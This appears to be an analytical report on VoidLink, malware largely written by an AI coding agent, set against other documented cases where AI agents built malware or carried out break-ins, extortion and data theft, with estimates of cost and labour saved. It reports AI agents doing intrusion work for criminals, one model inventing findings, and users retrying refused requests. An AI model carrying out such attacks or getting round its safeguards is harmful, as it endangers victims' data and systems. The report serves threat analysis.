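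### Was it crime?

Ankura attributed VoidLink to cybercriminals in January, before anyone had reported an intrusion. Talos uses the more neutral term "threat actor". It called VoidLink "defense contractor grade" partly because of the tool's user permissions, which Talos rarely sees in similar tools and considers crucial for operations that need "legal and corporate oversight". Because of these permissions, Talos could not rule out that the activity was a red-team exercise, in which specialists test an organisation's defences by attacking its network with its permission.

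Most of what Talos describes does not look like an authorised test. Such tests normally have an agreed list of targets, but UAT-9921 scanned whole blocks of addresses and used hacked servers to scan outside the victims' networks. Its activity also lasted about five months and affected companies in two industries. A testing firm with several clients could account for some of this, but it would have little reason to scan machines that did not belong to those clients. The use of stolen passwords and software exploits is not evidence either way, because authorised testers use them too.

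If UAT-9921 had no permission to enter these systems, what its members did is illegal in most countries. But security specialists generally use "cybercriminal" for someone who wants money, not for a spy, and no published source establishes that UAT-9921 wanted money. Talos does not report what the intruders took, or whether they demanded payment or sold access. Having victims in the financial sector does not prove a financial motive, since banks also hold information that spies want.

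VoidLink's credential-stealing plugins would be useful to either a thief or a spy. None of the 35 plugins that Check Point Research listed encrypts files for ransom or mines cryptocurrency, two common ways to make money from hacked servers. An operator could add a plugin for either, however. Check Point thought the framework was meant for surveillance and long-term access, which fits espionage somewhat better than quick profit.

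Talos does name a financial motive when it finds one. In August, *UAT-10147 deploys SPECTRE* (Chen, 2026) described another Chinese-speaking intruder whose custom malware, including a Linux rootkit, showed signs of AI-assisted development. UAT-10147 also put tools for search-engine fraud on the servers it hacked, which made clear how it earned money. Talos reported nothing comparable for UAT-9921.

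There is no good evidence of a government link either. Malpedia's "China-nexus" label, which readers may take to mean the Chinese state, goes further than Talos did. "Defense contractor grade" describes the software's quality and design, and Talos does not claim that a defence contractor made it.

The developer's legal position is even less clear. Someone who carried out the intrusions or knowingly supplied the intruders would be a criminal in the ordinary legal sense, but someone who sold a testing tool that a customer then misused might not be. The phrase "lone cybercriminal" therefore assumes that VoidLink's developer worked alone and is a criminal, and nobody has established either.

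### After February 2026

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a firmer attribution or a new sighting of UAT-9921. Malpedia's entry for the group lists only two reports, both from February. Elastic's March analysis of the rootkits identified no victims.

The intruders may have stopped using VoidLink, or victims and security companies may have kept later cases private. Analysts may also have come across newer versions without recognising them, particularly if the developer removed the debugging information that made the early samples easy to identify.

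## Earlier and later cases of individuals using AI for cybercrime

Check Point Research called VoidLink the first advanced malware written almost entirely by AI. Many readers probably took this more broadly, as the first time one person had used AI to do a gang's work, or the first time such a person had harmed anyone. Other cases from 2025 and 2026 show that these claims need to be assessed separately.

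The answers depend partly on what the AI did. It can be a builder, writing tools that people then use in an attack, or an operator, carrying out the attack by running commands on victims' machines and choosing the next step from the results. VoidLink is a builder case, since Cisco Talos saw no sign that UAT-9921 used AI in its break-ins. Several criminals have used a coding agent for both jobs.

Building tools seems to be the more common use. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, studied 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, reports that 67.3% of the accounts had used AI for offensive tooling such as malware. Anthropic concluded that "orchestration", roughly how well users organise AI systems to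 do the work, now separates high-risk users from low-risk ones better than technical skill does. The sample includes only people Anthropic caught, so it may miss careful experts.

### Builders before VoidLink

FunkSec, the ransomware group that Check Point uses as its contrast to VoidLink, was inexperienced and appeared to be developing its malware with AI, but it attracted a lot of attention. In December 2024 it published the names of more than 85 supposed victims, more than any other ransomware group that month, according to Check Point Research's *FunkSec* (2025). But many of the datasets it leaked came from older hacktivist campaigns, and The Record, a security news site, reported that none of the listed victims had publicly confirmed an attack. Some ransom demands were as low as $10,000.

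Cyber Daily's *Inside FunkSec, the self-taught hacker supported by AI code* (2025) describes a group of at least four members, although its headline mentions only one hacker. One member, in Algeria, probably worked on the code. FunkSec may therefore resemble one possible version of the VoidLink story, in which one person directs the AI on behalf of a group. The case is reasonable evidence that inexperienced people could produce ransomware with AI by the end of 2024, but poor evidence that they could do much harm with that ransomware.

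A better example of a novice builder comes from Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), published in August. Somebody in the UK had been selling ransomware on criminal forums since at least January 2025. The ransomware cost $400, or $800 with a web console and C2 tools. The seller also offered a tool for hiding programs from antivirus software for $1,200.

Anthropic thought the seller could not have written or debugged the encryption without Claude, though it called the dependence only "seemingly complete". If that is right, this was skill uplift, which nobody has established for VoidLink's developer. But an AI provider sees only what its customers ask for, and people often ask for help with things they could do themselves. Anthropic named no buyers or victims, so the sales listings are better evidence of what the seller offered than of any harm the ransomware did.

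The same report has one page on the closest precedent for VoidLink. A Russian-speaking developer with strong knowledge of Windows relied heavily on Claude to write malware that could avoid detection, steal data and take instructions through a messaging service. Anthropic classified the case as "no-code malware", an odd label for someone who understood assembly, a low-level programming language. As with VoidLink, the person apparently supplied much of the expertise while the model wrote most of the code.

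Samples of this malware appeared on VirusTotal within two hours of Claude writing the code. Anthropic considered the uploads a sign of possible use against victims because they came from Russia, the UK and Ukraine. As with VoidLink's samples, the developer could also have uploaded some of them. Anthropic did not publish the program's size or an analysis of its code, so outsiders cannot tell how close it came to VoidLink in quality.

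### Operators before VoidLink

The main case Anthropic described in August 2025 was an extortionist who used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to break into networks and steal data, then threatened to publish the data unless the victims paid. Claude also studied the victims' finances to suggest ransom amounts and wrote the ransom notes. Anthropic wrote that the operation had "potentially" affected at least 17 organisations in about a month, including hospitals, emergency services and government bodies.

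Anthropic's report gives the ransom demands as $75,000 to $500,000 in one part and as occasionally exceeding $500,000 in another. Anthropic did not report that anyone paid. The theft of medical and financial records is better evidence of harm than the amounts demanded, which show what the extortionist hoped to earn.

This person was probably not a beginner. They had given Claude a written guide to their preferred methods, which suggests some experience, although they could have had help with that too. In an interview quoted by the security news site OODA Loop, Jacob Klein, the head of Anthropic's threat-intelligence team, described them as a "sophisticated actor" who could now do alone what had needed a team, which is scale uplift. Anthropic's summary of the whole report gives more prominence to people with few technical skills, so a reader could easily take the extortionist for one of them.

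Anthropic had much better evidence of the AI's role than Check Point had for VoidLink, because it could examine the use of its own model, while Check Point had only the files left on a server. However, the examples in Anthropic's report are simulated, so outsiders cannot check the originals. An AI provider also sees accounts rather than people, so "one operator" may be partly an inference, much as "a single individual" was for Check Point.

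Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes a campaign by a Chinese state-sponsored group that targeted about 30 organisations and got into a handful. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. In one illustrated sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack.

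The percentage covers the attacks but not the framework that the group first had to build to coordinate many copies of Claude. People also chose the targets and decided when to move from reconnaissance to breaking in. Claude sometimes made things up, reporting passwords that did not work and presenting public information as new discoveries, so someone had to check its results.

The spies in this campaign had AI run the attack but relied on freely available testing tools and wrote little malware of their own, whereas VoidLink's users broke in by ordinary means but had new malware that AI had probably written. The spies were also well resourced and professionally coordinated, so the campaign is not evidence of what an individual can do. Anthropic nevertheless predicted that groups with less experience and money could now potentially attack on this scale, and one extortionist already roughly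 fitted that prediction when Anthropic published it.

### Many easy targets

AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes a less capable intruder, a Russian-speaking person or small group that got into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February 2026. Amazon learned how they worked because they had left their plans, tools and victims' details on a publicly accessible server, as VoidLink's developer had. The campaign began two days before Check Point first described VoidLink.

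The intruders used at least two commercial AI services to plan attacks and write tools. They got into the firewalls through weak passwords, and Amazon did not see them exploit any flaw in the firewalls' software. In several organisations they then stole the complete password database. But they mostly failed at anything harder, and recorded these failures in their own notes. When a network differed from the AI's plan, they could not adapt, and when an attack program did not work, they could not repair it, so they moved on to easier targets.

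Some victims owned several firewalls, so fewer organisations were affected than the number of firewalls suggests. The case is still good evidence of scale uplift and of the limits of skill uplift in early 2026. Amazon wrote that so many custom tools would normally suggest a well-resourced development team, which is close to what Check Point first thought about VoidLink. But the tools in this case were simple and broke in unusual conditions. A large amount of varied code is therefore weak evidence of professional-group capability. The argument that VoidLink shows such capability depends on Check Point, Sysdig and others having examined the quality of its code.

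The security company Trend Micro obtained over 200 session logs from another Russian-speaking criminal, who worked alone and called himself "bandcampro". He used Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, to run a botnet of eight infected computers, all at a dental clinic, which gave him access to the clinic's database. Trend Micro's *Six Minutes to Compromise* describes how he had the agent move the botnet to a new command-and-control server in March 2026 with one short instruction.

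The new server was running after six minutes, the figure used in the title. When he came back from a break an hour and a half later, none of the infected computers had connected to it, and the agent needed his help to fix the problem. By Trend Micro's own timeline, the botnet was working again two hours and forty minutes after he began. VoidLink's headline figure was likewise the time to its first working implant, which was shorter than the time to the finished framework.

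Trend Micro also calculated that the AI had written 89% of the text in the logs and the man 11%. It described this as twelve times his word count, though those percentages make it about eight. The amount of text is a poor measure of work, because agents write at length in response to short instructions. Trend Micro put the AI's share of the coding at 100%, which is more informative, but the code was not advanced. The company thought an experienced developer could have written it within a day.

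This man had been running a political channel on the messaging service Telegram for five years and had about 17,000 subscribers, according to Trend Micro's *One Man, One AI, One Fake Persona*. He turned to AI for fraud and password theft in September 2025. He was experienced at manipulating people, but the channel is little evidence of how well he could program. When Gemini refused to write a program that would spread by itself, he gave up and moved on to something else, which is a better clue. He may have been unable to write it himself, or may have decided it was not worth his time.

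The logs are some of the best evidence in any of these cases because they contain the exchange between the person and the model, which VoidLink's files mostly lack. They show that a man gave the orders, left nearly all the technical work to the agent, and gained eight computers this way. Relying heavily on AI therefore does not guarantee a large operation.

### Stronger cases from later in 2026

By the autumn, investigators were describing individuals who had used AI to do more damage. The most ambitious in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) was a French-speaking hacktivist, someone who breaks into computers for a political cause. In the spring of 2026, this person targeted 42 European political parties, media outlets, think tanks and related organisations, and broke into at least 14. From one campaign platform alone, they took about 140,000 records that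 included people's political opinions.

With Claude's help, the hacktivist found an undocumented flaw in website software and exploited it against at least four victims. They also used Claude to build a search service where anyone could look up supporters of the targeted political movement by name, and loaded it with tens of millions of rows of stolen data. Anthropic wrote that "just one person" had created the whole platform. This combination of software development and successful attacks goes further than anything established about VoidLink's developer.

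Anthropic does not describe the hacktivist's earlier skills, so the case is much better evidence of scale uplift than of skill uplift. The company also acknowledges that it chose notable cases, not typical ones. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* follows Anthropic's broader conclusion that AI has removed the skill advantage of state hackers. But states and gangs have the same models as everyone else. Anthropic linked the most extensive operation in the report to Russian state espionage, and some of the criminals belonged to ShinyHunters, an established extortion collective.

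The best evidence of how much AI changes one criminal's output comes from South Korea. On 26 October, police in Seoul announced a case against seven suspects who had allegedly stolen 8.2 million pieces of personal information from more than 90 organisations (Yonhap, *Cybercrime ring busted over AI-powered data theft targeting hospitals, businesses*, 2026). The suspects had demanded a combined 360 million won from 38 of the organisations. The thefts began in September 2025, but the alleged ringleader started using an AI coding agent and an automated system for testing network security only at the end of August 2026. He broke into 60 companies in the next 44 days, according to a Taiwanese report (何, *南韓首偵AI輔助駭客案 七人遭捕竊逾800萬筆個資*, 2026).

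If the other 30 or so break-ins all came earlier, the ringleader went from about one every twelve days without AI tools to more than one a day with them, roughly a fifteenfold increase. This figure is rough because he may have chosen easier targets or worked longer hours once he had the tools, and because the numbers come from police rather than a trial. Nobody can make the same comparison for VoidLink, because its developer left no record of similar work without AI.

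Some coverage also simplified his background. He had studied arts and sport and told investigators that he had learned hacking from videos and blogs. A Korean daily's headline, *‘누구나 해킹’ 현실화… 비전공자가 AI로 개인정보 820만건 탈취* (유, 2026), begins by saying that "anyone can hack" has become reality. But he had also worked at a security company from 2019 to 2022, carrying out mock attacks. *Hackers Steal 8.2M Records From 90 South Korean Organizations* (Ticong, 2026) more accurately describes AI as accelerating dozens of breaches. The police said that an attack on this scale used to take a hacking organisation and that one hacker could now do it with AI, though they were still investigating six alleged accomplices.

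A week earlier, Reuters' *How one hacker used AI agents and a few thousand dollars* (2026) had reported on a Chinese-speaking hacker whose AI agents broke into the websites of more than 100 companies in about two weeks. The victims included the farm-equipment maker Deere and the engine maker Cummins. According to the article, Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, had found about two dozen exposed copies of an AI platform called Cairn that people were using for malicious purposes, and he could watch them work. He concluded that commercially available agents could now complete complex intrusions without human help.

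The evidence for this case is unusually good because Fagerland saw the attacks as they happened and Reuters identified the victims by reviewing the hacker's activity. The harm is less certain, since Reuters could not establish how much data the hacker took, if any. Nothing is known about the hacker's skill. It may have mattered little because agents did almost all the work, but somebody still had to set up the platform and choose the targets. Deccan Chronicle's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Dollars* (2026) reports an estimated cost of about $5,000.

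Other attackers worked at a similar pace. In September, The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) described a financially motivated actor with a system of several AI agents. "Actor", the usual word in such reports, can mean one person or a group, so not every story of this kind is about an individual.

It can also be unclear whether an individual is a criminal. PhantomRaven was a campaign of booby-trapped packages on the public code library npm. In September, CrowdStrike linked it to a bug-bounty hunter, someone who earns rewards by reporting security flaws. The person behind 88 of the packages had contacted the security company Endor Labs in March to deny malicious intent. They said they had collected information to show organisations that they were vulnerable, possibly for a reward. Endor Labs found no sign that the packages had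 taken passwords or other secrets, which fits this explanation.

Someone who has earned bug bounties may still be a criminal. One of the ShinyHunters affiliates in Anthropic's September report claimed to have collected bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that he or she had also broken into and extorted.

### The cases side by side

| Case | Who acted | Prior skill | What AI did | Harm | Evidence |
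|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FunkSec, late 2024 | At least four people | Low | Builder: helped write ransomware | Over 85 claimed victims, none publicly confirmed in early reports | Group's own claims, malware samples |
| UK ransomware seller, 2025 | Apparently one | Low, as judged from requests to Claude | Builder: wrote most of the difficult code | Sales offers, no named victims | AI provider's records, forum posts |
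| Russian-speaking developer, 2025 | Apparently one | High | Builder: wrote most of the malware | Possible victims | AI provider's records, VirusTotal samples |
| Extortionist, 2025 | Apparently one | Probably experienced | Mostly operator, also builder | Data theft, potentially from 17 or more organisations | AI provider's records |
| State-linked spies, 2025 | A professional group | High | Operator: 80–90% of tactical work | A handful of break-ins | AI provider's records |
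| VoidLink, 2025–26 | Probably one developer, perhaps within a group | Probably high | Builder: wrote almost all the code | Several companies, though perhaps through an earlier version | Exposed files, several analyses of the code, one report of victims |
| Firewall intruder, early 2026 | One person or a small group | Low to medium | Builder and planner | Over 600 firewalls, some whole networks | Exposed server |
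| "bandcampro", spring 2026 | One | Practised in fraud, technical skill unclear | Operator and builder | Eight computers at a clinic, plus some stolen passwords | Over 200 session logs |
| French-speaking hacktivist, spring 2026 | One | Not reported | Operator and builder | At least 14 organisations | AI provider's records |
| South Korean ring, 2025–26 | Seven suspects, one main hacker | Three years at a security company | Coding and automated attacks | 8.2 million records, extortion | Police investigation |
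| Cairn user, October 2026 | One, as reported | Unknown | Operator: almost all the work | Over 100 companies' websites, data theft unclear | Live observation, checked by reporters |

The cases with the most victims mostly involve AI as an operator, or as both builder and operator, since malware harms nobody until somebody uses it. An AI operator mainly lets one person attack more places at once. The higher victim counts do not mean that each attack is more dangerous. Anthropic noted in September that a person had directed every step of several of the most serious break-ins it had seen.

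The table is probably a poor guide to how common each kind of case is. Five of its rows rely on information from one company that can see how people use its models, and three rely on criminals having left files or systems exposed. Someone who builds malware with a model running on their own computer, and keeps their server private, would not appear in either group.

### Which "first" VoidLink can hold

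VoidLink has a good claim to be the first documented advanced malware framework written mainly by AI, but it was not the first malware framework of any quality written that way. The UK seller's $800 kit, which appeared almost a year earlier, meets the ordinary definition of a framework because its ransomware, management console and C2 tools worked together, and Anthropic called its design modular. Check Point Research's claim therefore depends on the word "advanced", which has no agreed test.

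I think the claim still holds, because several companies have examined VoidLink's code and found it unusually capable, and nobody has published a comparable analysis of the 2025 malware. The Russian-speaking developer's program is the most serious rival. A full analysis from Anthropic might show that it is simpler than VoidLink, or that the claim is wrong. The claim therefore needs the word "documented", and the softer wording in Check Point's blog post is safer still.

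The extortionist used AI to do a group's work alone before VoidLink's developer did. Anthropic had identified the extortionist's activity by June 2025, five months before the first date in VoidLink's plans. It used nearly the same language as Check Point did for VoidLink, writing that one operator could now "achieve the impact of an entire cybercriminal team". Both comparisons with a team are the companies' own judgements. The extortionist found victims, broke in, stole data and demanded money, which is most of what a criminal group does, whereas VoidLink's developer is known only to have made a tool.

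If the claim covered only work that would normally take a software team, VoidLink would be a strong candidate. But one person would also have to have done that work, and this is the least certain part of the story.

VoidLink wasn't the first case with victims either, since the extortionist's victims date from mid-2025 and the earliest that Talos connects with VoidLink date from September. FunkSec's victim list is older than both, but so much of its data was recycled that the list can't establish which case had victims first.

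More narrowly, VoidLink might still be the first advanced framework written mainly by AI that intruders used against real companies. This would require at least one victim to have been infected with the version that the AI wrote. Talos has not said that any were, but a dated sample from one of the January 2026 infections could settle this.

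## What VoidLink suggests about the speed and cost of making malware

If the project's own test report is accurate, VoidLink reached 88,000 lines of code seven days after its earliest plan, or about 12,600 lines a day. Someone reading 400 lines an hour, which is quick for checking unfamiliar code, would need about 31 hours to read one day's output. Unless much of the code was older, the developer can't have reviewed most of it line by line and must have relied on tests, spot checks or the agent's own reports.

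To turn this pace into labour saved, one also needs an estimate of how long the same work would have taken without AI.

### Estimates of the labour saved

The leaked plan scheduled three teams for 30 weeks each. Check Point Research does not report how many people each team was supposed to have, but one to three people per team would make it 90 to 270 person-weeks of work. If a single developer did all of it in one week, AI cut the labour by a factor of 90 to 270.

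But the developer had not finished the plan after a week, so this calculation divides the work needed for the whole project by the time taken to reach a first version. Cisco Talos mentions two months, or about nine weeks, which better matches the framework Check Point described in January and reduces the saving to between 10 and 30 times. Talos also knew of victims from September. Counting from the start of that month to the test report of 4 December gives 13 weeks and a saving of 7 to 21 times. Even 13 weeks may be too short, because somebody had to write the first version before intruders could use it.

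Using the 20 weeks in the earliest planning document instead of 30 would lower all these figures by a third.

A standard formula for turning lines of code into labour gives a much higher estimate. The American engineer Barry Boehm published COCOMO, the Constructive Cost Model, in 1981, using records from 63 software projects. In its basic form, for small teams doing familiar kinds of work, the formula is:

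effort in person-months = 2.4 × (thousands of lines)^1.05

The 2.4 is the number of months one person needs for the first thousand lines. The exponent is slightly above 1 because larger programs take more coordination, so doubling the length multiplies the effort by about 2.07. For VoidLink, 88^1.05 is about 110, and 2.4 × 110 is about 264 person-months. That is 22 years of work for one person, or roughly 1,140 person-weeks. Boehm's setting for the most demanding software would give 776 person-months.

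The table shows the saving under each assumption, if one person built VoidLink.

| Estimate of the work without AI | Person-weeks | Saving over 1 week | Saving over 9 weeks | Saving over 13 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30-week plan, one person per team | 90 | 90 times | 10 times | 7 times |
| 30-week plan, three people per team | 270 | 270 times | 30 times | 21 times |
| COCOMO, 88,000 lines | About 1,140 | About 1,140 times | About 127 times | About 88 times |

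The two methods' estimates differ by a factor of 4 to 13, before accounting for AI. The plan would match the COCOMO estimate if each of its teams had about 13 people.

Neither is a good baseline. A language model wrote the plan, and its schedule may look realistic without reflecting how long such work takes. COCOMO is at least based on real projects, but programmers in the 1970s had worse tools and far less ready-made code. Boehm also left comments out of his line counts, but VoidLink's 88,000 lines may include them, and language models tend to write a lot of comments. If a person could have implemented the same features in half as many lines, the COCOMO estimate would drop to about 128 person-months. The developer also started from some existing code, which neither estimate accounts for.

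Lines of code are a poor measure of value. The longest stand-alone rootkit that Elastic found amounts to only 1.3% of the 88,000 lines, yet the rootkits are among the hardest parts of VoidLink to write. An agent that produces thousands of lines of dashboard code in an afternoon saves a lot of typing, but not the work that the fewest people can do.

Cisco Talos thought a small team would have struggled to meet the two-month timeline without AI, which offers a rough check. If "small" means three people, the work would normally take more than 27 person-weeks, so one person doing it in nine weeks saved at least two-thirds of the labour. Talos did not explain how it reached this opinion, but the opinion doesn't depend on imaginary teams or a line count.

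A saving of 3 to 30 times is therefore defensible for a lone developer, but the figures above 90 are not. If three people shared the work for nine weeks, the plan's figures would imply a saving of only 3 to 10 times.

VoidLink is also a smaller product than some of the frameworks it resembles, so a funded team building a rival to Cobalt Strike would have had more to do. According to Talos, most frameworks support Windows and macOS early on, while VoidLink appeared to have working implants only for Linux. Talos found clear indications of a Windows version but could not obtain a sample.

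### What the developer may have paid

No published source gives what VoidLink's developer spent. TRAE SOLO was a paid product, and according to TRAE it was included in the company's Pro plan. OneDollarVPS's *Trae AI Pricing and Plans*, a third-party guide, lists Pro at $10 a month, or $3 for the first month. These are May 2026 prices, so they only approximate what a subscriber paid in November 2025. The software directory Codnaut lists a first-month discount for the version of TRAE released on 4 December 2025, along with optional add-ons for faster requests, which a heavy user might well have bought.

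Some of the later work may have cost even less. AI Insight Log, in *Trae China SOLO Goes Free*, reports that TRAE promised to make SOLO free by 25 December for everyone using its Chinese edition, though the change came late and users then faced long queues. Nobody has said which edition VoidLink's developer used.

Subscriptions can hide the real cost of computing, so a useful comparison is the price per token, the fragments of text that models read and write. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* in July 2026. It reports that 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, a model released in the month of VoidLink's first plan. If VoidLink had needed a billion tokens, a guess on the high side for a project of this size, they would have cost about $850 at that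 rate.

Suppose a programmer costs $1,000 a week, for a round figure. The plan's 90 to 270 person-weeks would then cost $90,000 to $270,000. The developer's nine weeks would be worth $9,000 at the same wage, and three months of TRAE would add about $30. AI would therefore cut the cost by a factor of about 10 to 30, nearly the same as the saving in labour, because the tool adds so little. Comparing the planned wages with a $10 subscription alone would make AI look thousands of times cheaper than people, but it would leave out the developer's time.

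This saving matters only to someone who wants their own framework. Criminals could already use tools such as Cobalt Strike, and the British seller in Anthropic's 2025 report asked $800 for ransomware with a web console. Nine weeks of skilled work is expensive by comparison, but it produces a tool that defenders have not seen before.

### Who can get the same uplift

Price did not keep other criminals from doing what VoidLink's developer did, since a subscription cost about $10 a month. Check Point Research looked at criminal forums in January and February 2026 and found people of all skill levels interested in running AI models on their own machines, mainly to escape moderation, bans and surveillance by the provider. Their cost estimates ran from $5,000 to $50,000, with 3 to 12 months for training, and even the lowest estimate would cover a $10 monthly subscription for more than 41 years.

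Forum users admitted that such models "hallucinate a lot" without a large investment. A seller of C2 set-ups and tools for evading security software decided that running a model locally was "more of a burden than something productive", and still found commercial models useful despite their restrictions. RAPTOR's developers, who make a legitimate security research tool, found in their own tests that commercial models reliably wrote attack code that compiled, at about three cents per vulnerability, while the output of local models was "often broken". Code that compiles does not necessarily work, so three cents is not the price of a successful attack.

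Most of the forum users Check Point Research describes therefore had access to models as good as the developer's, but used them badly. Some simply gave a model a long list of malicious programs they wanted. The digest attributes VoidLink's quality to a disciplined method combined with knowledge of security, and most of the forum users seemed to lack at least one of these. However, this evidence comes from selected posts, and the digest does not give the number of users studied or the share who worked in each way.

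The method is probably easier to acquire than the knowledge. RAPTOR consists largely of text files that turn an ordinary coding agent into a specialist in finding and exploiting flaws, and criminals have shared it on forums. Check Point Research's partial replication of VoidLink also supports this, since the model could produce similar code once it had the developer's specifications. People who could not have written a good plan may be able to copy one, but they would still have trouble when the result failed in a way the plan did not cover, as the intruder in Amazon's firewall case did.

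The forum evidence on local models is also dated. By July, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, trailed the leading closed models by four to seven months on AISI's cyber tests, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Opus 4.5 on simulated multi-step attacks. At list prices, a run of 100 million tokens cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the weaker DeepSeek V4-Pro.

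These tests measured hacking, so they do not show that GLM-5.2 could have built VoidLink. But they make the complaints of early 2026 a poor guide to what criminals can do now. A person can also rent an open-weight model by the token instead of buying hardware, which avoids most of the cost that worried the forum users. AISI found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of these models.

### What remained expensive

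As far as anyone can tell, AI did not supply all the expertise behind VoidLink. The project started with an architecture file of unknown origin, and someone had to judge which of the model's proposals were good. If the developer spent years learning to do that, the labour estimates above leave those years out. A newcomer would need that time too, unless a model could replace the experience.

The ten attempts at one rootkit component suggest that testing also took effort. Testing against security products is particularly awkward because some of them send suspicious files to the vendor.

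UAT-9921 got into the first machine using stolen passwords and Java flaws, and may also have used malicious documents, according to Cisco Talos. Stolen passwords take money or effort to get, and using a coding agent to build the malware for the next stage doesn't reduce either.

The developer failed to keep VoidLink secret. Check Point published its first analysis 47 days after the date on the earliest plan, and a week later it described how the malware was made. A tool loses much of its value once security companies can recognise it. The agent's extra files probably made this problem worse, but AI also reduced the loss, because someone who can rewrite a framework in a few weeks has less reason to keep it hidden than a team that has spent $200,000 on it.

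Newer models have not clearly solved the problem of staying hidden on a victim's network either. In September 2026, the security company Irregular compared OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on short, separate tasks. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the newer model succeeded every time at finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85%, but scored 52% at evading detection, up from 51%. VoidLink's developer put a lot of work into evasion, so this may be the part of the project where a person's knowledge is still most valuable.

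### Trials of AI help

VoidLink has no control group, but researchers have run experiments on related tasks. AISI commissioned the research institute RAND to test how much AI helps less skilled people attack computers. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026) reports on a randomised trial in which half of the 157 participants could use AI. The trial ran from September 2025 to January 2026, when UAT-9921 was also using VoidLink.

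The participants tried to complete three attack chains. On the easiest, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among people with a technical background. Among participants who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and the technical group was 1.4 times faster. Neither these speed differences nor most of the differences in completion were statistically significant. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI.

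AI helped novices most with the first questions in a chain. Aguirre and colleagues think it gave them some basic skills and the motivation to continue more than it gave them a steady advantage. The AI also refused at least one request from half of the people who had it, and 40% of those refused had to ask at least three more times.

The trial is decent evidence that 2025 chatbots did not turn novices into capable intruders. It is weaker evidence about VoidLink, whose developer was probably not a novice, used an agent instead of a chatbot, and had no eight-hour limit for building the software.

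Either the agent or the newer models made a large difference. RAND's researchers later gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running models from early 2026. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Code solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers used simple instructions containing no real security knowledge and stepped in only when a program got stuck.

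They concluded that anyone able to install Claude Code could now do the same. That seems likely, although no novices took part in the second study. The models and the way of using them both changed between the studies, so it is unclear which made the difference. One model also benefited from progress another had left on a target, so not every result came from a fresh start. Still, within months the harder challenges went from nearly impossible for people with a chatbot to cheap for an agent. This is the best evidence so far for skill uplift in hacking.

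More experienced people may gain mainly in speed. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* covers a 72-hour contest in which 120 teams using AI agents and 958 human teams attempted at least one challenge. The AI-assisted teams' solve rate was 3.2 times that of the human teams overall, but only 1.69 times among the top 5%. The best human team solved more challenges than the best AI-assisted team. The top AI-assisted teams were several times faster than their human rivals, although AI-assisted teams were slightly slower on average.

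The teams chose whether to use AI, so the two groups may have differed in skill or commitment from the start. The speed results also conflict with RAND's trial, in which novices seemed to gain more speed than technical people. But a speedup of several times for experts is close to the lower estimates for VoidLink, and it comes from watching people work rather than from a language model's schedule.

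### A hardened network for $168

By the end of 2026, the price of running an attack had become more striking than the price of writing malware. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had broken through Zero Energy, the institute's hardest simulated company network, without human help. AISI had built the network with strong security controls and had not planted a route for the models to find.

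GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and the quickest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, needed a median of 42.6 hours and $429. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes the test conditions, several of which made the task easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. The network had automatic defences but no security staff watching it. A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended, so they started roughly where an intruder with a foothold would, but without any passwords. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real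 users, which gave the models less to search but also fewer ways in. The models had no internet access, which an attacker would normally have.

Because of the setup error, the $168 does not include the full cost of getting in from outside. It mostly covers moving through a network from the inside, the stage of an attack that VoidLink is for. The test did not measure what VoidLink does best, which is staying hidden for a long time while someone is looking for it. The published cost also can't be used to calculate uplift, because AISI has not reported how long human experts would take on Zero Energy. Some coverage compared the model's five hours with the five months it took to build the network, but that comparison doesn't measure uplift either, because building the test is a different task from completing it.

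The models' behaviour may matter more for VoidLink than the price. The models formed and tested ideas about the network. They built or repaired tools as needed, as Cisco Talos had predicted agents would. An agent that can do this has less use for a large collection of ready-made plugins, so some of the work that went into VoidLink's 88,000 lines of code might no longer be necessary.

Ordinary users cannot get GPT-6.2 Astra without its safeguards. OpenAI offers a more permissive version only to approved security specialists and monitors its use. If open-weight models stayed four to seven months behind, one with abilities similar to Astra's would arrive between about March and June 2027. AISI warned in July that its estimate of the gap could not be used to predict whether open models would match the biggest recent advances, so the delay could be longer.

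*UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen a marked increase in AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency thought AI was lowering attackers' costs, largely because agent-based hacking tools were widely available and worked with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. It had not seen these attackers exploit any new kind of weakness, and their activity was noisy and easy to detect, though the agency warned that future tools might be quieter.
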